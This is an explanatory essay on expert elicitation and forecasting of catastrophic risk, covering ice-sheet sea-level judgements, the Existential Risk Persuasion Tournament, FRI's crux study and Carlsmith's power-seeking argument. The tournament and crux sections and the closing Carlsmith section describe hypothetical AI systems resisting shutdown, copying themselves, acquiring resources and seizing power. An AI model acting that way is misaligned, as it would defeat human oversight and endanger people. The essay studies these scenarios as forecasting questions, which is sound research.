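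These differences are useful only if the weights improve forecasts on new questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 of the panels. When they used the same seed questions to set the weights and to score the result, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 panels. That test favours performance weights, because they had been fitted to the same answers. Colson and Cooke then set the weights with about 80% of the questions and scored the result on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights still beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 panels. With all 49 panels, Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights did better in 42.

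Performance weights beat equal weights on the product of calibration and information because their distributions were much narrower. Their average calibration score on the held-back questions was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. An engineer choosing between pipe designs may accept that trade-off, but it is more worrying in forecasts of catastrophe, because a forecast that is too narrow may miss the worst outcomes.

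The weights made less difference to single best guesses. Typical errors were 65% larger when analysts averaged the experts' medians than when they used the median of the performance-weighted distribution. They were only about 13% larger when analysts used the median of the equally weighted distribution. Most of the improvement over averaging medians therefore came from asking experts for ranges and pooling their full distributions.

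### Clemen's objection

Robert Clemen, a decision analyst at Duke University, questioned in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008) whether the weights encourage experts to report their beliefs honestly on each separate question. He also questioned whether the weights help on questions that the analyst didn't use to set them.

The first doubt is about the model's scoring of a whole set of answers together. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, defends this with two imaginary weather forecasters who each make 1,000 forecasts of rain, spread evenly from 5% to 95%. Rain follows the first forecaster's forecasts exactly as often as stated, while for the second it always rains when the forecast is above 50% and never when it is below. A score closely related to the Brier score, added up day by day, rates the second higher, even though it always rains when that forecaster says 65%. The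 second forecaster is more useful to anyone who has learned to reinterpret the numbers. Nobody has the record needed to do that for forecasts of a catastrophe, so it matters more that the stated probability can be taken literally.

To test his second doubt, Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to forecast the answer to the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that strong would happen about 21% of the time.

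Cooke replied that this test is biased against performance weights. Colson and Cooke explain why with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert says the chance of heads is 80% and the other says 20%, so they deserve equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert, who now gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast then gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. The same happens in reverse if the analyst removes a head, so the test always makes performance weighting look worse than it is.

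Cooke instead split the seed questions of 13 studies in half and used each half to forecast the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. He put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.12%, but that is the probability of more than 20 successes. The probability of 20 or more is about 0.5%. The comparisons also aren't fully independent, since each study supplied two with the same experts.

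The coin example shows a flaw in Clemen's test, and later tests with larger held-back sets mostly support Cooke's method, but Cooke co-wrote both of those later evaluations. Colson and Cooke also report that other researchers, using the one-at-a-time test on 40 older studies, found no significant difference between the two kinds of weights. All these tests use held-back seed questions as a substitute for the questions the panels were set up to answer, because analysts rarely learn the answers to those.

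### Twenty-two experts on the ice sheets

In climate science, the classical model is best known for its use on the ice sheets of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. Computer models of the ice omit or simplify several processes that could speed up its loss, and by 2018 satellites had observed the sheets for only about 25 years. For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues brought together 22 specialists in 2018 at two workshops, one in Washington and one near London.

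The specialists estimated how much ice each ice sheet would gain from snowfall and how much it would lose, mainly through meltwater runoff and the discharge of ice into the sea. They did this for four dates up to 2300 under two assumed paths of warming, one levelling off in 2100 at 2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures and the other at 5 °C. Because the warming was assumed, they didn't have to judge how much carbon dioxide people would emit or how strongly the climate would respond.

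They also answered 16 seed questions about ice sheets. Bamber and colleagues left out the forecasts of two participants who had misunderstood the definitions or the baseline. Among the other 20, calibration scores ranged from about 0.00000001 to 0.52. The best-scoring cut-off would have kept only two experts, so the team chose 0.01 to represent more of the panel. This kept eight experts, two of whom still had 58% of the weight between them.

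With 5 °C of warming, the median estimate was that the ice sheets would raise sea level by 51 cm by 2100, and the 95th percentile was 178 cm. For 2 °C, the figures were 26 cm and 81 cm. Adding the expansion of warmer seawater and the melting of mountain glaciers brought the 95th percentile for the total rise in the 5 °C case to more than 2 metres, over twice the upper figure that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had given in 2013. The forecast assumes 5 °C of warming and does not estimate how likely that is.

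### Which assumptions lengthen the tail

The total depends on whether the three ice sheets lose unusually large amounts of ice together. If their losses were independent, the chance that all three would exceed their own 95th percentiles would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If their losses always rose and fell together, it would be one in 20. Bamber and Willy Aspinall had set the dependence themselves in an earlier elicitation, using simple assumptions, but in 2018 the team asked the experts to estimate it.

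For example, if discharge from Greenland exceeds its 95th percentile, the chance that runoff also exceeds its 95th percentile is 5% if the two are independent and higher if the same heat drives both. The common Gaussian model of dependence can understate this chance, because it treats extremes as nearly independent even when ordinary values are strongly related. Experts estimated the dependence only for 2100 with 5 °C of warming, and between different ice sheets they estimated it only for discharge. The team then assumed the same dependence at every date and under both warming paths.

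Bamber and colleagues found that including dependence raised their estimates by roughly 15%. Their supplementary results also show how much other choices moved the 95th percentile. The figures below are in centimetres and exclude the rise from ice loss continuing at its 2000–2010 rate, which would add about 8 cm by 2100 and 23 cm by 2300.

| Choice | 2100 | 2300 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight experts, performance weights, 5 °C (the published choice) | 170 | 966 |
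| The same, with the ice sheets independent | – | 823 |
| The same eight experts with equal weights | 179 | 1,070 |
| US workshop only, best-scoring cut-off | 157 | 750 |
| European workshop only, best-scoring cut-off | 198 | 982 |
| Eight experts, performance weights, 2 °C | 73 | 403 |

The assumed warming matters most, since moving from 2 °C to 5 °C more than doubles the 95th percentile at both dates. Dependence between the ice sheets adds about 17% in 2300. By then, the choice of experts and cut-off can matter more than dependence, with the best-scoring US combination 22% below the published one. Cooke and colleagues tested performance weighting on this panel by calculating the weights from every possible set of 13 of the 16 seed questions, using the best-scoring cut-off each time. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and seven of them had weights ranging from zero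 to 100%, depending on which questions were left out. The published forecast used a lower cut-off, which spread the weight more widely, and removing any one expert changed its scores little. Colson and Cooke report that an earlier ice-sheet panel did slightly better on held-back questions with equal weights.

The experts' views about Antarctica also lengthen the upper tail of the forecasts. In the 5 °C case, their median estimate of East Antarctica's contribution by 2300 was only 10 cm, but the 95th percentile was 498 cm. They had to consider processes such as marine ice cliff instability, in which tall ice cliffs at the sea's edge might collapse under their own weight and expose still taller cliffs behind them. GlobalMass' *Plain language summary* cites this poorly understood process as part of the reason the ice sheets alone could add more than 7.5 metres to sea level by 2200.

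### What later work has said

In *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections* (2022), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues looked at the reasons the experts had given. Surface melting in Greenland was a dominant source of uncertainty this century. In Antarctica, the main uncertainty about ice flow was how well floating ice shelves would hold back the ice behind them. Ice flow in East Antarctica became important only in the next century and with high warming.

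*Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024) reanalysed the dependence judgements with a more flexible model. The model links the processes in pairs and can make their extremes occur together more often than their ordinary values would suggest. In this model too, dependence made very large rises more likely. But the reanalysis used the same experts' judgements, so it is not an independent check on whether the dependence is real.

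Research on the ice itself has partly weakened the case for cliff collapse, one of the mechanisms behind the most extreme forecasts. In 2024 Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues simulated Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica and found that cliff collapse was unlikely to cause a runaway retreat there this century. Their simulations didn't rule out rapid ice loss from other causes.

The IPCC used the 2018 elicitation in its Sixth Assessment Report (2021), but kept it separate from the projections it had more confidence in. For very high emissions, it gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 and said, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out. A coastal planner can therefore use the likely range for an ordinary sea wall and check a nuclear plant or a flood barrier against the higher figure.

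### Does skill on seed questions carry over?

In the shuffling test, experts who judged their uncertainty well on one seed question tended to do so on others, which gives some reason to think the skill carries over to questions without known answers. In Resources' *Science forecasting special sauce*, Cooke says that good forecasting isn't associated with citations or status. An expert whose ranges are far too narrow for measured quantities is probably also overconfident about unmeasured ones, which is a good reason to give that expert less weight.

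A high score is weaker evidence that an expert can be trusted about the distant future. The seed questions tested the ice experts' ranges for single quantities, not their judgements about dependence. Sixteen questions are also too few to test the upper tail well. The chance that none of the 16 true values exceeds an expert's 95th percentile is 44% if the expert is calibrated, and 19% if true values exceed that percentile twice as often as they should. That result is therefore only about 2.4 times as likely for the calibrated expert, and testing a stated probability of one in 1,000 would take far more questions.

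Experts who are perfectly calibrated on past measurements might still misjudge a process that nobody has seen. If ice cliffs can collapse in a chain reaction, most of the evidence from the past few decades predates the start of that collapse. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections* notes that it is hard to calibrate experts for unprecedented events with poorly understood causes. It also cites Le Cozannet and colleagues, who argue that no single probability distribution is adequate because expert knowledge of sea-level rise fits too many different ones. Even three percentiles from an expert don't determine the shape of the tail. In *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet*, Antarctica's projected contribution depended considerably on which curve the analysts fitted to the experts' answers, especially in the tail.

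The safety researchers Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander asked a broader version of this question in *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (2017). Organisations trust a risk estimate more when it comes from experts, especially when several of them contribute and follow a formal procedure. Rae and Alexander asked whether these things also make the estimate more valid, and doubted that validity rises as much as confidence. One difficulty is that experts hardly ever find out whether their estimates for very rare accidents were right. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a later forecasting contest, had the same difficulty when they scored people on short-run questions.

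Morgan takes a more favourable view of elicitation, provided that the experts have real evidence to summarise and nobody treats their answers as an easy substitute for research. He wants them to state numbers, because words hide disagreement. The lowest probability that members of a US environmental advisory committee would call "likely" varied by a factor of about 10,000. He is more cautious than Cooke about merging experts' judgements into one distribution. Where experts disagree about how the world works, an analyst can run the calculation separately for each of them and see whether the decision changes. A sea-wall planner could then see whether the extra height is needed on most experts' views or only on those of the few who expect Antarctic ice to collapse quickly.

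## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its follow-up

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, scored forecasters for decades before he studied forecasts of catastrophes. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he gave specialists three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and asked how likely each was. The project ran for almost 20 years, according to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*. The specialists barely beat a rule that gave every outcome a one in three chance. They did far better than Berkeley undergraduates, a rarely quoted result that Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*.

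The more accurate specialists, whom Tetlock called foxes, drew on many ideas and qualified their claims, while the hedgehogs relied on one big idea and overrated their foresight. They all made their forecasts alone, which Cato Unbound, an online magazine that held a symposium on the study, describes as "hardly the ideal forecasting method". Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project put people in teams and produced the superforecasters, but their record comes from questions that resolved within about two years.

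Forecasts over decades are much harder to learn from. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, an essay from the funder Open Philanthropy, explains that past forecasters rarely attached probabilities to such forecasts, and that there is often no simple baseline to compare them with. One exception is a set of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. In these, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Forecasters had plenty of history to learn from on both topics.

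### How the tournament worked

From June to October 2022, Tetlock and other researchers affiliated with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease, climate or existential risk in general. They answered up to 172 questions about dates from 2024 to 2100. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, listed a commitment of at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and pay of $2,000 to $10,000, depending on accuracy and engagement.

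The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. They next worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's summary of its arguments. The organisers also gave prizes for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, hoping that good arguments would spread.

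The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what other participants will say. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the basic version. The organiser divides strong forecasters at random into two teams and asks each team to predict the other's median forecast. Neither team knows the other's answer, but each knows that the other is studying the same question carefully, so its best strategy is to work out a careful answer itself. The scores are ready in days instead of decades.

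Honest effort is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can score better by changing strategy alone. But another equilibrium is for everybody to write 1% without thinking, since 1% would get a perfect score if both teams expected it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical. They call the method a silver standard, to be trusted only where it also predicts real outcomes. People who score well on it do tend to be more accurate on short-run questions. Nobody can yet check whether that holds for forecasts about 2100, and teams that share a mistake will score just as well as teams that share an insight.

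### The forecasts of 2022

The medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute. The organisers used the usual 10% threshold for a catastrophe and counted a fall in population to below 5,000 as extinction by AI.

| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
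| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Participants stopped updating these forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Newer panels have since answered similar questions.

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, at 4%, but less likely to kill everyone, at 0.074%. Their separate medians for extinction by AI, nuclear war, disease and natural causes add up to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. Medians don't have to add up, and participants may have had other causes in mind, but the difference is a reason not to treat these figures as accurate to several decimal places.

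In relative terms, the two groups disagreed more about the near future than about the end of the century. The experts' median for extinction by AI before 2030 was 0.02%, 200 times the superforecasters' 0.0001%. Their median for 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'.

The participants disagreed about whether advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it could plausibly kill everyone. Doubters argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to seek them out. They also expected people to defend themselves. Others replied that an AI might want to stop people from shutting it down, that it could use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, and that it would only have to succeed once. Both sides cited the record of AI forecasting, with some noting that past forecasts of advanced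 AI had been poor and others that recent progress had been faster than forecast.

A survey after the tournament helps to show whether the groups disagreed about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive or about how dangerous it would be. The organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070, defined as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the world just as deeply. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The gap between the groups shrank from ninefold to sixfold, but it should have closed if they had disagreed only about timing. Only about 20 AI experts answered, but the result suggests that most of the disagreement was about what would happen after AGI arrived.

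The organisers also asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave the largest share to AI. A superforecaster could think AI very unlikely to cause extinction and still consider the problem underfunded.

### Why so few minds changed

The participants had four months, financial incentives and access to each other's arguments, but hardly anyone changed their mind. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians sifting the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for evidence to support what they already believed, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support of the second explanation, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for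 the next few years, and overestimated how worried the others were about the long run.

The failure to converge is by itself a weak sign of bias, since even rational Bayesians would stay close to their starting beliefs with so little evidence. The lack of evidence less easily explains why participants misjudged other people's views, although someone whose colleagues all worry about AI might make that mistake honestly.

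The tournament's format may also have discouraged participants from changing their minds. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant doubted that comment threads could handle such complex topics and wished for video calls. Another recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded from memory, and described the team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Commenters also cited dropout rates of 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in catastrophe. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that treats preventing extinction as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

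In both groups, participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts (reciprocal scoring) gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction by AI was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. This would favour the lower estimates if reciprocal scoring measures accuracy about the distant future, but the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters. Many superforecasters know each other and have discussed forecasts for years, so they may have known what the others would say.

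People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and disease. Someone's general sense of how fragile the world is may therefore affect their estimate for AI as much as anything they believe about AI.

### The spread within each group

Estimates within each group differed far more than the two groups' medians did. In the tournament's published data, the highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of extinction by AI before 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, shows that the AI experts' estimates for the next few years ranged from one in 100 billion to one in 10.

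Part of the explanation is that a probability has no natural lower limit. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it must be well under 20 billion and well over 10,000, which limits how wrong even a bad guess can be. A guess about the probability of human extinction has no such limits.

titotal also blames a misplaced kind of modesty. Asked whether the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next 50 years, someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might say 5%, because going lower would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so the modest answer is roughly 700 times too high.

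Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps can enlarge small differences. Two people who differ threefold on each of five steps will differ 243-fold on the result. The steps may also depend on one another. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. But a candidate who survives the early stages is usually more likely to survive the later ones, and Trump won the nomination.

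Data on past events may not help much. titotal extended a statistical pattern from more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to an attack that would kill everyone, and got a probability of three in a billion over 50 years. The known attacks cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the calculation extends the pattern over another seven. If the trend line curved very slightly downwards, the probability could be 1,000 times smaller.

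### Percentages or "one in X"

When the organisers surveyed the public, the answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. They asked 912 college graduates for probabilities as percentages, and the median was 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1-in-X". The median fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction, to one in 15 million, and by a factor of 600,000 for extinction caused by AI, to one in 30 million.

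titotal thinks the likeliest explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number comes to mind first. Percentages call to mind numbers between 1 and 100, while "1-in-X" and lightning call to mind very long odds. The survey changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. Nor does it show which answers are nearer the truth.

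A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the institute's announcement, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That sounds right, but the organisers didn't test it. Even an effect a thousand times smaller than the one on the public would change an estimate 600-fold, while the experts and superforecasters were only about eight times apart on extinction by AI. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that researchers don't yet know how to elicit very low probabilities.

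### The first 38 results

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares them with the forecasts. Overall, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts were in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

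Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the average probability they gave to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
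| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four. If the results were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would make them about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. But all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by less than four to one.

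The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology. The overall tie therefore doesn't mean the two groups are equally good on every subject.

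Individual participants easily beat educated members of the public, but they failed to beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suited these rules. The risk that worries people about AI is a sudden break in the trend, which neither rule can predict.

Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians probably beat the no-change rule, though the evidence for this is weak. They didn't beat trend extrapolation.

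### No link between accuracy and views on risk

Short-run accuracy did not show whose long-run forecasts to trust, though the organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Giving more weight to the participants with the best scores, as Cooke's method does with seed questions, would not move the panel's long-run estimates in any consistent direction.

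This result is about the opinions of accurate forecasters. It doesn't show that accuracy over three years is unrelated to accuracy over eighty, because nobody has scored the eighty-year forecasts. It also doesn't show that the low and high estimates are equally good. At most, it means that neither the concerned nor the sceptical participants can claim to be the better short-run forecasters.

The test may also have missed a weak relationship. With around 170 people, luck alone can produce a correlation of about 0.15 in either direction. Scores on 38 questions also depend partly on luck. If luck accounted for half the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and views on risk would be measured as only about 0.14. In the institute's survey of the public, where accuracy varied more, the more accurate people tended to give lower estimates of risk.

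Another problem is that participants agreed much more about the next few years than about the end of the century, as *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports. If sceptical and concerned participants gave similar answers to a question, its outcome can't favour either side. Some questions that resolve in 2030 may distinguish the two sides better. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists, while domain experts gave 9%.

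### Twenty-two people look for cruxes

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that FRI ran in April and May 2023 to find the sources of disagreement about the danger from AI. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify where they disagree. FRI recruited 11 people who were sceptical of the danger, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about it. For eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

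The participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that would last at least a million years. The sceptics' median began at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but the discussion did not account for all of the change. Three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

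The starting medians are the 0.1% and 25% that Lohn cites. The organisers chose the participants for their disagreement, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, referred many of the concerned participants. The figures therefore don't measure how common either view is.

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides disagreed because they hadn't listened to each other. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Participants in this study spent up to 100 hours on a single question and still barely changed their forecasts, though readers of the tournament's results had suggested that its few months of scattered discussion had been too little.

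The researchers then tested whether the groups had different expectations for the next few years. Participants proposed events that might happen by 2030 and estimated how their forecasts for 2100 would change if each event did or didn't happen. The researchers scored each event by its value of information, which measures how much a person should expect their belief to change once they learn whether the event happened.

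### Working through a crux

Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples of a useful crux, one for a concerned participant and one for a sceptic. The last three rows of the table use entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, to show how much each question would settle. For a probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when the answer is certain.

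| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the crux event happens | 20% | 20% |
| Risk if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Entropy now | 0.811 | 0.081 |
| Expected entropy once the answer is known | 0.769 | 0.073 |
| Share of uncertainty removed | 5% | 9% |

For the concerned participant, the question reduces the expected entropy from 0.811 to 0.2 × H(6.2%) + 0.8 × H(29.7%), or 0.769. An oracle who revealed whether AI would cause the catastrophe would reduce it to zero, so the question is worth about 5% as much as the oracle. Rosenberg and colleagues found that half or more of the members of each group had a question worth at least 5–10% as much as the oracle.

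The answer to a question can change both people's forecasts a lot without bringing them closer together on average. Suppose the two people in the table are considering the same event, and both give it a 20% chance. If it happens, their forecasts will be less than 3 percentage points apart, and if it doesn't, more than 29. The average of these gaps, weighted by probability, is 24 points, the same as the gap now. Each person's two conditional forecasts have to average out to that person's present forecast, so the expected gap can't shrink while they agree on how likely the event is. It can shrink if they disagree about that, because the outcome will then surprise one of them.

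The researchers measured this with a second score, the value of discrimination, which is the expected change in the gap between two people's forecasts. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

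Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave this event a chance of about 1%, but that their estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to about 1% if it happened. The event had a low value of information for them only because they didn't expect it to happen. By the entropy measure, learning whether it happened would remove about 2% of their uncertainty on average. The concerned participants would become less worried if AI progressed for years without systems gaining these abilities.

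Cruxes also overlap, so someone whose estimate has already risen because of METR's findings may learn little from the next alarming test. Participants answered questions about each crux separately, and their answers didn't show how large the overlap was. FRI's conditional trees address this by ordering the questions. An analyst starts with the most informative question, then looks for the best follow-up question given each possible answer.

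For example, suppose the concerned participant's event doesn't happen, leaving a risk of 29.7%. A second event then has a 30% chance, and the risk becomes 50% if it happens and 21% if it doesn't. The tree now has three ends:

| Path | Chance of following it | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First event happens | 20% | 6.2% |
| Only the second event happens | 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% | 50% |
| Neither happens | 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% | 21% |

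Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 25% again, as it should. Together, the two questions remove about 11% of the participant's uncertainty, compared with 5% for the first alone. FRI has used AI experts' forecasts to build a tree of this kind. Each extra level needs forecasts conditional on more suppositions, and experts have little practice at making such forecasts.

### What still divided the two groups

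The two groups' best cruxes were mostly different. The concerned participants' best cruxes were about research on making AI do what people intend, though they would also have changed their forecasts in response to a war between major powers, which might speed up investment in AI. The sceptics' best cruxes were about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The near-term economic effects of AI, which get a lot of public attention, mattered little to either group. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether other members of that group would change their minds.

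The sceptics gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100, and the concerned participants gave 88%. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as AI that is better than people at the thinking involved in over 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that some tasks would always be ones only people could do. The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everybody and how well society would respond.

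The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned participants gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable, and the sceptics gave 30%. Karger sees this as a sign that much of the disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous. That is partly right, but the question covered both a longer period and a wider set of harms, and either could explain why the forecasts were closer.

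If the sceptics' 30% risk were spread at a constant rate over the thousand years, the probability of such an outcome before 2100 would be about 2.7%. That is more than 20 times their 0.12% forecast for an existential catastrophe by then, so they must either expect most of the danger to come later or be including harms that humanity would survive.

The most basic disagreement was about what to treat as normal. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species that wiped out large mammals on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were of little use in forecasting.

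In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) summary, one reader argued that the concerned group had to make a long argument, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the past. Another reader accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that this one had not persuaded people with good forecasting records. The first reader explains well why the two sides argue so differently, but this gives no extra reason to believe the concerned group's conclusion. FRI would like to find out whether people who trust such arguments forecast better or worse than people who don't.

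## One argument in six premises: Carlsmith on power-seeking AI

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) split the argument that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, which makes the argument easier to check. He multiplied the six probabilities and got about 5%. Carlsmith worked for Open Philanthropy at the time, but in the post that released the report, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he said it gave his own rough views, not the institution's.

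The argument starts from the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals would have a reason to seek it. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Carlsmith contrasts such systems with a nuclear accident. A capable system that sought power would work against the people trying to contain it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

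### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, and their plans realistically account for what they could do with power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He gives each premise a probability conditional on all the earlier ones, so he can multiply the probabilities.

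| Premise | Kind of claim | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | Empirical forecast | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | Empirical forecast, partly conceptual | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | Technical forecast that rests on a conceptual claim | 40% | 20.8% |
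| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | Empirical forecast | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Empirical forecast of a vaguely defined event | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | Mostly a value judgement | 95% | 5.1% |

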